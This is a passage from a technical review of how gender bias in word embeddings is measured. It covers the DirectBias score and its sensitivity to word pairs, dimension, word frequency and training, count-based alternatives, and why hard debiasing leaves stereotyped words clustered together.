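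The experiment compared a linear and a nonlinear way of removing gender, and neither removed all of it. After linear removal, the guessing program was still right 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result is evidence that nonlinear methods have no clear advantage, but weaker evidence that a linear subspace contains all the gender information. The linear hypothesis also allows that subspace to have more than one dimension. If it had five, DirectBias with a single g would miss the other four.

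### How much depends on the pairs?

Whether an occupation leans male or female can depend on which of the ten pairs is used. Zhang and colleagues scored 320 occupations with each pair separately, keeping the sign to show the direction of the lean. Only about a quarter of the occupations leaned the same way on all ten pairs. Agreement between the pairs, measured by kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.45. With a close variant of the score, *surgeon* leaned male with the pair *she* and *he* but female with *woman* and *man*.

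The size of the scores was also unstable. On average, 69% of the changes from one word pair to another moved an occupation's score by more than 0.053, the standard deviation of scores across frequent words. This version of the score doesn't divide by the length of the difference between the pair's vectors, so pairs whose words are further apart give larger scores. But dividing by this length only lowered the figure to 66%, so scaling isn't the main reason for the instability.

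Small changes in word form had similar effects. Capitalizing *gal* and *guy* reduced the agreement on occupations almost to chance (0.03), while capitalizing *she* and *he* reduced it less (0.65). With *she* and *he* as the pair, *surgeon* leaned male and *surgeons* leaned female.

These tests are stricter than an ordinary use of DirectBias. A leaning close to zero can easily change sign, which DirectBias ignores. DirectBias also averages over many words, usually with a g that combines several pairs. But the results undermine claims about a single occupation based on a single pair. They also confirm that parallel differences are desirable, since occupations' leanings agreed more between pairs whose differences had a higher cosine.

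Zhang and colleagues also checked the pairs against words whose gender they knew or could look up. The average kappa was 0.42 on 26 animal names, such as *lioness* and *rooster*, and 0.17 on 58 words for traits that a 1974 psychological inventory classes as feminine or masculine, such as *compassionate* and *assertive*. On the traits, *mother* and *father* scored highest, at 0.45, while *woman* and *man* scored 0.07 and *girl* and *boy* scored slightly worse than chance. Some of these errors are understandable, since *lion* can refer to either sex and stereotypes may have changed since 1974. Still, a pair that classifies obviously gendered words well can do little better than chance on subtler ones.

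The same paper casts doubt on the best-known evidence that *woman* minus *man* stands for gender, the analogy "*man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to *homemaker*". In the Google News vectors, *man* and *woman* have a cosine of 0.77, so going from one to the other is a small step. *Computer programmer* and *homemaker* have a cosine of 0.50, compared with an average of 0.13 for random words. The analogy search starts at *computer programmer*, takes this small step and isn't allowed to return its starting point. It therefore tends to find something similar to *computer programmer*, whether or not the step represents gender. For example, the top answer to "*man* is to *apple* as *woman* is to ..." is *apples*. This criticism doesn't apply to DirectBias, which doesn't involve such a search.

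In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) examined where such word lists come from. They collected 178 lists of "seed" words, which represent a group or concept, from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven papers reused lists from earlier bias research, often from Bolukbasi and colleagues. Reuse makes results easier to compare, but a word can have a different frequency or meaning in a new body of text. One list of female seeds included *nanny*, *librarians* and *socialite*. An evaluator who built g from such a list would be comparing occupations with a direction that already included occupational stereotypes.

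The choice of word list could change a conclusion. Antoniak and Mimno compared several published lists of female words with a vector for unpleasantness. The lists gave similar results in an embedding trained on reviews of romance novels, but the results varied widely in one trained on reviews of history books and biographies. The Google News vectors showed similar variation.

Coherence measures how well a direction separates the two word lists that produced it. It is calculated by ranking the whole vocabulary by cosine with the direction and comparing the average ranks of the two lists, and it runs from 0 (no separation) to 1. Family words such as *sister* and *brother* scored 0.91. A list with *countrywoman*, *sororal* and *witches* on one side and *countryman*, *fraternal* and *wizards* on the other scored only 0.38, although its words are just as gendered by definition. In one example,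 shuffling the words so that they no longer formed natural pairs also reduced coherence. Shuffling can have this effect when the direction comes from PCA, but it doesn't change a direction calculated as the difference between the two lists' means.

### Several directions and more than two genders

When the pairs have little in common, Schröder and colleagues suggest using several directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already done so in their debiasing method, though not in the DirectBias formula. Given k perpendicular directions b₁ to b_k, each of length 1, one replaces a word's absolute cosine with g by the length of its projection onto the whole subspace:

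‖w_B‖ = √(cos²(w, b₁) + ... + cos²(w, b_k))

With k = 1, this is the absolute cosine again. With more directions, a word's leaning has no single sign because a length can't be negative, so the signed average that normally complements DirectBias isn't available. An evaluator can still look at each cosine separately, but the later components may represent something like the verb *to grandfather* and have no female or male end. Adding a direction can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, so scores with different k aren't comparable. In the two-dimensional counterexample, two directions span the whole plane, so every word scores 1.

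Several directions are also the natural way to represent more than two genders. Stańczak describes gender in its modern sense as including a person's own identity, how they express it, how society perceives them and what it expects of them. A single axis from female to male reduces these to one contrast. A word can score 0 because it has nothing to do with gender, because it is linked equally to women and men, or because it refers to non-binary people. A word for transgender people, for instance, should be as close to the female words as to the male ones. When it is, DirectBias gives it a perfect score, even if the embedding places it next to insults.

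SAME has a version for any number of groups. Schröder and colleagues choose one group as the default, subtract its average vector from each other group's average vector, and make the resulting directions perpendicular. Three groups thus give at most two directions. The choice of default affects a word's cosine with each direction, but not the total length of the word's projection. If two directions overlap before they are made perpendicular, the shared part counts only toward the first.

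Finding suitable words is the harder problem, and adding directions can't make up for a group that has none in the embedding. *They* is the obvious word to add to *she* and *he*, but it is usually plural, so the second direction would probably reflect number more than gender. Antoniak and Mimno warn that word lists drawn from government population data are especially prone to reductive definitions of gender.

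### Languages with grammatical gender

Stańczak defines grammatical gender as a system that sorts nouns into classes by how other words agree with them. In Spanish, *mesa* (table) is feminine, so it appears with feminine articles and adjectives, as *mujer* (woman) does. An embedding learns from neighbouring words, so *mesa* is likely to lean female even if the text contains no stereotype about tables. This breaks the fourth assumption, because *mujer* and *hombre* (man) differ in grammatical class as well as in social gender, and g mixes the two. DirectBias averaged over a large Spanish vocabulary would partly measure grammar.

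Spanish words for occupations are also difficult to use. *Enfermera* is a female nurse and *enfermero* a male one, so an English list of neutral words that includes *nurse* has no direct translation. An evaluator could estimate a grammatical gender direction from nouns for objects and remove it before estimating g, but this might also remove some social gender. Alternatively, the evaluator could restrict N to nouns with one form for everyone, such as *artista*, and check that the articles around them don't reveal gender. With either method, Spanish and English scores would not measure the same thing.

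### Checks for a set of pairs

An evaluator can run the following checks before using g, with nothing more than the embedding and the word lists:

1. Calculate the cosine between every two pair differences, always subtracting in the same order. Negative values mean that pairs contradict each other, and values near zero mean that they have little in common. For the ten original pairs in the Google News vectors the average is 0.5.
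2. Find g both by PCA and by the mean difference, and measure the angle between them. If it is more than a few degrees, calculate DirectBias both ways.
3. Leave out one pair at a time and recalculate g and the score. A large jump identifies a pair like the two outliers in BERT.
4. Rank the whole vocabulary by cosine with g and read the words at both ends, as Antoniak and Mimno did to confirm their directions by hand. If verbs, names or plurals dominate one end, g contains more than gender.
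5. Test g on gendered words that played no part in building it, such as *lioness* and *rooster*, and include some that are less obvious than *queen* and *king*.
6. Repeat the calculation with capitalised pairs and with plural forms of the neutral words. If the score changes by as much as the difference between two embeddings, it can't show which of them is more biased.

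## What besides gender bias moves the score?

Even word vectors with no connection to gender would get a DirectBias score above zero, because chance leanings towards either end of the gender direction add to the score. The size of these leanings depends on the number of dimensions in the vectors. The training algorithm and the frequency of the words also affect the score.

### The chance level

The chance level is the DirectBias we would expect if the neutral words' vectors pointed in random directions. Since all directions are then equally likely, we can treat g as the first axis of the space. If a word's vector has length 1, its cosine with g is its first coordinate. In d dimensions, the squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1. No coordinate tends to be larger than the others, so the square of the first coordinate averages 1/d, and the coordinate's typical size is about 1/√d.

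*Accumulated Random Distances in High Dimensions* (2020) shows that such a cosine approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. At c = 1, the chance level is therefore

E|cos(w, g)| ≈ √(2 / (πd))

At c = 2, the expected score for random vectors is exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. The absolute cosine between one random vector and the gender direction has a standard deviation of about 0.60/√d, so the average over n independent words has a standard error of about 0.60/√(dn).

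| Dimensions | Chance level, c = 1 | Chance level, c = 2 | Standard error for 327 words, c = 1 | Standard error for 50 words, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.113 | 0.0200 | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.0100 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| 200 | 0.056 | 0.0050 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 300 | 0.046 | 0.0033 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 768 | 0.029 | 0.0013 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains with a picture why random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If one vector is the north pole of a high-dimensional sphere, most of the sphere lies close to the equator. With the gender direction as the pole, DirectBias averages the word vectors' distances from the equator, which are small but not zero for random vectors.

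The original score of 0.08 came from 327 occupations in 300 dimensions. Random vectors would score 0.046 on average, with a standard error of 0.002. The original score is about 17 standard errors above that, so chance would practically never produce it, but it is only 1.7 times the chance level. The variances of independent random and systematic leanings add, so the share due to chance has to be estimated from variances rather than by subtracting 0.046 from the score. If the occupations' cosines were normally distributed around zero, an average absolute cosine of 0.08 would imply a variance of about 0.010, and chance would supply 0.0033, or a third.

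The same score can also be above chance in one embedding and below it in another, depending on the number of dimensions. A score of 0.10 is more than twice the chance level in 300 dimensions but below the chance level in 50, the number that one group of researchers used for vectors trained on language models' output. With 50 neutral words in 50 dimensions, random vectors would usually score between 0.09 and 0.14.

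### Why real vectors need their own baseline

Word vectors are not spread evenly in all directions. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) examined six English embeddings, including Google News, and found that the words in each share a large common vector, which is the average of all the word vectors. Its length is between a sixth and a half of the average length of a word vector. For Google News it is about a third (0.69 against 2.04).

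The common vector shifts every word towards the same end of g, regardless of the word's meaning, unless g is perpendicular to it. If the cosine between g and the common vector were 0.2, a Google News word vector of average length would shift by about 0.07, nearly as much as the whole original score. Subtracting *he* from *she* cancels the common vector, but the difference can still point partly in the same direction.

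Mu and Viswanath also found that, after removing the common vector, roughly ten of the 300 directions accounted for much of the remaining variation. The cosines will tend to be larger than the formula predicts if g overlaps with those directions, and smaller if it doesn't.

In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) found that cosines in fairly large samples of neutral words had a standard deviation of about 0.08, compared with 0.058 for random vectors in 300 dimensions. If cosines with g varied as much, the baseline would be about 0.064, and the original score would be only a quarter above it. This estimate is rough because they measured cosines between words rather than with a gender direction.

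It is better to estimate the baseline in the embedding under study. An evaluator can keep g and replace the occupations with random words of similar frequency, drawing a new set perhaps a thousand times. This tests whether occupations align with g more than other words do. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep the occupations and replace the defining pairs with random pairs, which tests whether occupations align more with gender than with an arbitrary difference between words. Shuffling the words of the original pairs is less suitable because some of the new pairs would still contrast a female word with a male one.

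Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence*, used a baseline of this kind. They averaged the absolute gender bias of every word in the vocabulary and counted an occupation as biased only if its own absolute bias exceeded that average. They assumed that a randomly chosen word is probably unbiased. Their cut-off for skip-gram vectors was 0.036, but they used a different measure and rescaled the results, so 0.036 can't be used as a cut-off for DirectBias.

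The choice of control words also matters. Words about human activities may be closer to words for groups of people even without any bias, so comparing occupation names with words like *ballpark* and *table* could make the occupations look biased just because they refer to people. For this reason, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak used one list of neutral words and another of non-stereotypical words about people.

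The words are also not independent of each other. *Surgeon*, *physician* and *doctor* have similar vectors, so if one of them has a large component along g by chance, the others probably do too. If the occupations had typical cosines of about 0.24 with each other, their absolute cosines with a random g would have a correlation of about 0.05. With 327 words, that correlation would make the standard error about four times as large, 0.008 instead of 0.002. The random-pairs baseline accounts for this because it uses the real occupation vectors.

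### Dimension and word lists

To test how the number of dimensions affects the score, Mirzaev and colleagues trained skip-gram vectors of several sizes on the same sample of 23,000 Wikipedia articles and calculated DirectBias for a list of occupations. The score fell steadily towards zero as the number of dimensions rose. They call the fall exponential, though the chance level falls more slowly, halving each time the number of dimensions quadruples.

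Mirzaev and colleagues argue that the lower scores of larger vectors do not show less bias, because the average absolute cosine between 1,000 random pairs of words also fell. The ranking of the occupations also changed little between embeddings with 128 or more dimensions. All the cosines shrank, but *nurse* stayed near the female end and *commander* near the male end.

They then added public GloVe embeddings trained on Twitter, on Wikipedia and news, and on web pages. DirectBias varied more with the training settings than with the corpus. In some cases, changing the number of dimensions even changed whether Twitter or Wikipedia scored higher. A difference between two published scores is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the texts unless both embeddings were trained with the same algorithm and settings. Dividing each score by its chance level would remove the purely geometric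 effect of dimension, but it wouldn't correct for the uneven spread of real vectors.

Even with the settings fixed, the score varies with the choice of words, so a difference between two average scores may be noise. Mirzaev and colleagues repeatedly resampled both the defining pairs and the neutral words, and recalculated DirectBias for 200-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on different Reddit forums. The politics forum had a higher average score than the pictures forum, but the difference was indistinguishable from noise (p > 0.5). The programming forum scored higher than the politics forum by more than resampling could explain (p < 0.001).

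### Random seeds and scoring rules

Training begins from random numbers, so two runs on the same text produce different vectors. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained 32 embeddings with different random seeds for each combination of three corpora and two algorithms, skip-gram and GloVe. The corpora were Wikipedia articles and two Reddit forums, on science and history. They scored words against 23 gender pairs using three rules:

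- the word's cosine with the male word minus its cosine with the female word, which they label "direct bias / word association";
- RIPA, short for relational inner product association, which projects the word's vector onto the pair's direction without first scaling it to length 1;
- the number of male-leaning words minus the number of female-leaning ones among the word's 100 nearest neighbours, divided by 100.

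None of these is the DirectBias average, despite the first label, but the first two measure the kind of individual leaning that DirectBias averages.

Most words got consistent scores across random seeds. Du and colleagues measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, and most words and most pairs exceeded 0.6 under every rule. Frequent words were more consistent: in skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, 0.1% of the full vocabulary fell below 0.5, about ten times the share among 10,000 common words. An average over hundreds of fairly common occupations should be more stable still, because random differences between training runs partly cancel, so seeds are a smaller concern than dimension.

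Scores were also mostly consistent across related words and across gender pairs, but this depended on the corpus. Eight mathematical words, including *algebra* and *calculus*, had consistent scores in the science forum but inconsistent ones in the history forum. It is therefore doubtful that their average in the history forum describes a single leaning of "mathematics".

Scores from the three scoring rules agreed poorly by the same statistic but were highly correlated (0.84 to 0.92), so they may disagree partly on how strongly words lean rather than on which words lean more. The training algorithm accounted for 43% of the variation between words in how well the rules agreed, and the corpus for 3%. For consistency across seeds, the figures were 18% and 1%. These percentages describe the reliability of the scores, not the amount of bias.

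### From word counts to vectors

To separate the text's effect on the vectors from the algorithm's, we need to know what the vectors would be if training reproduced the text's statistics perfectly. This is known for skip-gram. In its usual form, skip-gram learns to distinguish a word's real neighbours from k randomly drawn words. It gives each word a word vector, which evaluators normally use, and a context vector for when the word appears as a neighbour.

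As Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) explain in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that this training amounts to fitting a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, w) = log [p(x, w) / (p(x) p(w))] = log [p(w|x) / p(w)]

Here p(w|x) is the probability that a neighbour of x is the word w. With perfect training, the dot product of w's word vector and x's context vector, written x_c, is PMI(x, w) - log k. Let x be *she* and y be *he*. Subtracting the equation for y from the equation for x cancels both log k and p(w):

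w · (x_c - y_c) = log [p(w|x) / p(w|y)]

Ethayarajh and colleagues then assume that the context vectors are the word vectors multiplied by a constant λ. With g as the difference x - y scaled to length 1, the projection of w onto g becomes

RIPA(w) = w · g = (1 / (λ‖x - y‖)) × log [p(w|x) / p(w|y)]

The fraction in front of the logarithm is the same for every word, so RIPA is a scaled measure of how much more often w occurs near *she* than near *he*. It is zero when w is equally common near both and changes sign when the ratio passes 1. DirectBias uses the same inner product but scales the vectors first, so its cosines don't translate as directly into word counts.

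The derivation is exact only for a single pair and perfect training. Real training can't be perfect because 300 numbers per word are too few to reproduce a table with a column for every word in the vocabulary. Comparing the two sides of the equation is therefore a useful test, since any gap between them shows what training has changed.

### What training adds

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and calculated both sides for 432 words, averaging over the ten defining pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. These are the average absolute values for each group:

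| Group | Number of words | Expected from the text | Found in the vectors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition, such as *queen* | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 | +0.291 |
| Stereotyped, such as *nurse* | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 | +0.197 |
| Neutral, randomly chosen frequent words | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 | -0.006 |

The change for neutral words was indistinguishable from zero, so training doesn't make the vocabulary as a whole more gendered. For stereotyped words, the leaning in the vectors was on average 1.8 times what the text implied, but individual words varied widely. *Nurse* went from -0.190 to -1.047, where negative values are female, and *housekeeper* from -0.132 to -0.927. But *doctor* moved closer to zero, from -0.135 to -0.059, and *architect* switched from slightly female to male.

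Wrong estimates of the calculation's two constants could have inflated or deflated the expected leanings, but they would have affected all three groups, and the neutral words barely changed. The selection of the stereotyped words is a more serious concern. They came from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found by searching another embedding for pairs aligned with *she* and *he*. Words chosen for a strong leaning in one embedding will probably lean strongly in another, so part of the increase may come from the selection.

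Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to indirect similarity. Two words can end up close together because they occur together or, indirectly, because they share many neighbours, as *Toronto* and *Melbourne* do. Rekabsaz and colleagues found that the five shared neighbours contributing most to the female leaning of *nurse* were *midwife*, *nurse* itself, *matron*, *nursing* and *Filipina*. For *captain*, the top contributors included *commanded*, *quartermaster* and the name *Hugh*. *Nurse* therefore gets part of its female leaning from neighbours with female associations, in addition to sentences that mention a woman.

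Even with the same algorithm, the training text affects the score. Rekabsaz and colleagues added a copy of every sentence in their Wikipedia corpus with the gendered words swapped, so that *she* became *he* and vice versa, and trained new vectors. They checked ten occupations that had looked biased before, five towards women and five towards men. All ten moved towards zero and ended below the cut-off for bias.

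### Cosine or inner product?

Bolukbasi and colleagues scale every vector to length 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues object to this because a vector's length contains information. A skip-gram vector's squared length rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the word's frequency. After scaling, the dot products no longer reproduce the text's statistics.

As a result, a word with no gender leaning in the text can get a non-zero cosine with g. Suppose w has a dot product of 1 with both *she* and *he*, so its RIPA is zero. If the vector for *she* has length 2 and the vector for *he* has length 2.5, scaling both to length 1 changes the dot products to 0.5 and 0.4. The difference between the scaled vectors is not perpendicular to w, so DirectBias counts w as leaning female. For this reason, Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that DirectBias, like WEAT, can overestimate bias.

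This error comes from scaling *she* and *he* before subtracting them. If an evaluator calculates g from the original vectors and scales only afterwards, a word with a RIPA of zero also has a cosine of zero. Scaling the neutral words still changes the size of their scores, because the cosine is RIPA divided by the length of the word's vector. Two words with a RIPA of 0.3 and vector lengths of 2 and 3 have cosines of 0.15 and 0.10, although the log ratio in the text is the same for both.

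RIPA has its own drawback, since its size depends on the scale of the embedding. Mu and Viswanath report an average vector length of 2.04 in the Google News embedding and 8.30 in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages. At the same angle to g, a GloVe vector of average length would have the same cosine as a Google News vector of average length, but its RIPA would be about four times as large.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also expect RIPA to depend little on the choice of defining pair, but their argument holds only if the pairs have roughly the same difference vector. The ten original pairs meet that condition only loosely. Du and colleagues found in their tests that RIPA was no more consistent across seeds than the difference of cosines.

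RIPA is better for testing whether training has exaggerated a pattern in the text, because it allows the text and the vectors to be compared on the same scale. Cosine is better for studying software that compares words by cosine, as many search and ranking programs do, because vector length doesn't affect that software's results.

### Word frequency

If a word's frequency affects its vector, it may also affect the word's apparent gender. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) tested this by scoring each word on its average cosine with eight female words minus its average cosine with eight male words. In a public GloVe embedding, the roughly 3,000 most frequent words leaned male on average and rarer words leaned female. In the Google News embedding, the main effect was that the 100 most frequent words leaned strongly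 male.

To test whether frequent words lean male because they really occur in more male contexts, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words of Wikipedia into random order five times and trained new vectors on each version. Shuffling keeps every word's frequency but destroys its associations, so a sound measure should show no link between frequency and gender. The male leaning still increased with frequency under both skip-gram and GloVe, and it was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times.

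The likely cause is that the vectors encode frequency as well as meaning, and male words are more frequent. In the Wikipedia corpus, *he* occurs 11.8 million times and *she* 3.5 million times. Mu and Viswanath had already found that the two directions along which word vectors vary most are closely related to frequency. A gender direction built from a very frequent word and a less frequent one can easily pick up some of the difference in frequency.

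Valentini and colleagues didn't test DirectBias. But a difference of average cosines is proportional to the cosine with the mean difference, so the distortion they found also affects DirectBias when an evaluator uses the mean difference as g. The distortion could then make a list of common occupations score differently from a list of rare ones even if both were equally stereotyped. The original score of 0.08 is probably less affected, since few occupation names are among the 100 most frequent words in Google News.

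In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) varied the frequency of *he* in natural text by deleting random sentences containing it. They reduced it to a million, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences, while *she* stayed at more than three million. The remaining sentences used *he* in the same kinds of contexts, so words' gender leanings should have stayed roughly the same.

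As *he* became rarer, the gender leanings of words changed considerably, and differently for each algorithm. With skip-gram, very frequent words shifted towards female, while other words changed little. With FastText, which also uses parts of words, every word eventually leaned female. GloVe had the largest distortion. When *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* looked more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* could look more male than *wrestler*. In a separate test on shuffled text, the link between word frequency and similarity appeared in all 78 combinations of algorithm and settings tested.

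Valentini and colleagues suggest using female and male words of similar frequency, or duplicating documents until the frequencies match. Both are hard to do with several pairs at once. Matching frequencies also doesn't guarantee a good gender direction. *Girl* and *boy* are the best-matched pair on their list, at about 142,000 and 124,000 occurrences, but the pair did slightly worse than chance when Zhang and colleagues used it to classify feminine and masculine traits.

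### Measuring the text directly

If the question is about the text, one can skip the vectors and calculate the log ratio from word counts. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, propose this as a measure of bias:

Bias(w) = log [p(w|A) / p(w|B)]

A is a list of female words and B is a list of male words. The probabilities come from counting how often w occurs within ten words of a word from each list. In Wikipedia, the result for *nurse* is 1.32. Unlike a cosine, this result has a plain interpretation. Undoing the logarithm gives 3.73, so a word near a female term is 3.73 times as likely to be *nurse* as a word near a male term.

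Counts also come with a margin of error. For words that make up a small share of all neighbours, the standard error of the log ratio is approximately √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the number of times the word occurs near female and male terms. If the figure for *nurse* came from 400 occurrences near female terms and 100 near male terms, for instance, the standard error would be 0.11 and the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 3.0 to 4.6. This interval can't be calculated from the vectors alone, because they don't record how many occurrences a word's leaning is based on.

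Bolukbasi and colleagues warned that counts mislead because writers mention *male nurses* more than *female nurses*. That problem is much smaller for the count-based measure here because its word lists include pronouns, which writers use whether or not someone's gender is surprising. In the 2021 Wikipedia corpus, pronouns make up 86% of female-word occurrences and 94% of male-word occurrences. Frequency also causes less trouble, since on the shuffled Wikipedia the measure showed a slight male skew but no clear dependence on word frequency.

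Measures based on counts seem to work about as well as those based on word vectors. Valentini and colleagues compared each measure with the percentage of women in a set of US occupations. The correlation was 0.69 for counts and 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe vectors. For androgynous first names, it was 0.78 for counts and 0.75 for both kinds of vectors.

Counts are least useful for rare words, which may seldom occur near a gendered term. To fill gaps in the counts, Rekabsaz and colleagues estimate direct co-occurrence from a trained model by combining each occupation's word vector with the context vectors of gendered words. They compared this method with the average cosine to each gender's words and with a projection onto the first principal component of the pair differences, which is RIPA with several pairs. The table gives each method's correlation with the share of women in 40 occupations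 from US Labor Department data and 96 from census data.

| Measure | Skip-gram, 40 occupations | Skip-gram, 96 occupations | GloVe, 40 occupations | GloVe, 96 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the first component | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Difference of average cosines | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Smoothed direct co-occurrence | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Direct co-occurrence did better in three of the four comparisons, mostly by small margins. With 40 occupations, a correlation of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.1, so the table doesn't establish a firm ranking. It also gives no evidence that projecting unscaled vectors tracks the workforce better than cosines do. Agreement with the workforce is an imperfect standard too, since a text can be biased because it exaggerates the gender imbalance in jobs.

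Whether to exclude indirect associations depends on what counts as bias. Rekabsaz and colleagues give the example of pink, which may be linked to girls largely through words for clothes. A measure of direct co-occurrence would miss part of that stereotype, while vector similarity would include it but also pick up other shared neighbours that have little to do with gender.

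## Does a score of zero mean that the bias is gone?

Editing the finished vectors can bring DirectBias down to zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed one such edit, hard debiasing, in the paper that introduced the score. It removes from each neutral word's vector exactly the part that DirectBias measures, so a score of zero afterwards doesn't show that the stereotypes are gone.

### Neutralise, then equalise

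Hard debiasing has two steps once g is known. Neutralising subtracts from each neutral word's vector its component along g, then scales the result back to length 1:

w' = (w - (w · g)g) / ‖w - (w · g)g‖

Because g has length 1, g · g is 1, and one line of algebra gives the new projection:

(w - (w · g)g) · g = w · g - (w · g)(g · g) = w · g - w · g = 0

Every neutral word is now perpendicular to g, so DirectBias is zero for any positive exponent c. This holds for any g, even one picked at random, as long as the same g is used for the removal and the measurement. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) describes the direct bias as zero "by definition" after this step. The zero confirms that the program did the subtraction correctly, but it isn't independent evidence that the method worked.

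Equalising changes the gendered words. For a pair such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*, let ν be the part of their average vector that is perpendicular to g. The two new vectors are

ν + √(1 - ‖ν‖²) g and ν - √(1 - ‖ν‖²) g

The two words now differ only along g, so every neutral word is equally close to both. *Babysit* is as close to *grandmother* as to *grandfather*, though it is presumably still closer to both than to *gal* and *guy*. But equalising also deletes useful differences, such as the legal sense that only *grandfather* has. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offer a milder option, soft debiasing, which transforms the whole embedding to shrink the neutral words' gender components while changing the dot products between words as little as possible.

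Equalising doesn't affect DirectBias if g stays fixed, since the gendered words aren't in N. But it makes testing the neutral words against an equalised pair circular, because their cosine with the difference between the pair's vectors is now always zero. A meaningful retest has to use pairs that neither step used.

### The original evidence that it worked

Bolukbasi and colleagues also repeated their search for "*she* is to x as *he* is to y" after debiasing and asked crowd workers to judge the pairs. The share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 fell from 19% to 6%, and the number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same. Given "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to ...", the program now returned *physician* instead of *nurse*. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies hardly changed.

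The analogy test isn't independent evidence that the bias is gone, even though human raters judge the pairs, because the search ranks pairs by how well x minus y lines up with *she* minus *he*. If *she* and *he* are an equalised pair, their difference lies entirely along the gender direction g, and the difference between two neutralised words is perpendicular to g. The pair *nurse* and *surgeon* then scores zero and drops out of the ranking, however closely each word still resembles other stereotyped words. The stereotyped pairs that remain probably contain a word that the method exempted as gender-specific.

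Those exemptions greatly affect the result. Ethayarajh and colleagues counted how many strongly gendered analogies survive the subtraction when the classifier's extended list of gender-specific words is exempt. Only 16.5% of the appropriate analogies survived, compared with 80.0% of the stereotyped ones, the reverse of what debiasing is meant to do. They blame the list, which included *wolf cub* and *Au Lait* but missed *godfather*. They then tried neutralising a word only if it leans less along the usual gender direction than along one built from stereotyped pairs such as *doctor* and *midwife*. With this rule and the same subtraction, 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones survived.

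### Why the indirect-bias measure also falls to zero

The measure β gives the share of two neutral words' similarity that disappears when g is removed from both vectors. The figure of 67% for *receptionist* and *softball* therefore means that neutralising both words will reduce their cosine by two thirds. For *softball* with *homemaker* and with *waitress*, the reductions are 38% and 35%. Once both words have been neutralised, their vectors have no g component left to remove, so β is zero for every such pair.

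Bolukbasi and colleagues had no ground truth for indirect bias, so they looked at which occupations lay closest to the *softball* end of a line from *football* to *softball*. After debiasing, *receptionist* and *waitress* dropped out of the top five and *infielder* and *major leaguer* entered it, but *bookkeeper* only moved from second place to fourth. Its β with *softball* had been 20%, so most of their similarity lay outside g. We can't tell from β whether that part is related to gender, because β measures only the share of the similarity that comes from g.

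### Stereotyped words stay together

For most pairs of words, neutralising hardly changes the similarity. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 splits into a gender part and the dot product of what remains of each vector without g, w⊥ and v⊥:

w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + w⊥ · v⊥

If two words each have a cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction g, the original average for occupations, the gender part of their similarity is only 0.0064. Even if both cosines are 0.3, it is only 0.09. Most words that were neighbours before debiasing will therefore still be neighbours afterwards.

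Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured the consequences. They tested the hard-debiased Google News vectors and GN-GloVe, an embedding whose training concentrates gender in the last coordinate so that users can drop it. They labelled each word female or male by its projection in the ordinary version of the embedding, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. Then they tried to recover the labels from the debiased vectors in three ways:

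- They took the 500 most female and 500 most male words and let a clustering program sort the vectors into two groups by distance, without seeing the labels.
- They took the 5,000 words with the strongest leanings, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000.
- They calculated the share of male-leaning words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated it with the word's original leaning.

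| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows. *Nurse* no longer leans towards explicitly female words, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. Gonen and Goldberg also still found significant associations with WEAT when they used first names to represent gender, although the result for science and arts in the hard-debiased vectors was borderline (p = 0.047). They worry that a program that screens job applications could learn from past decisions to mark down some female-associated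 words, then extend the penalty to words with similar vectors, without using *she* or *he*.

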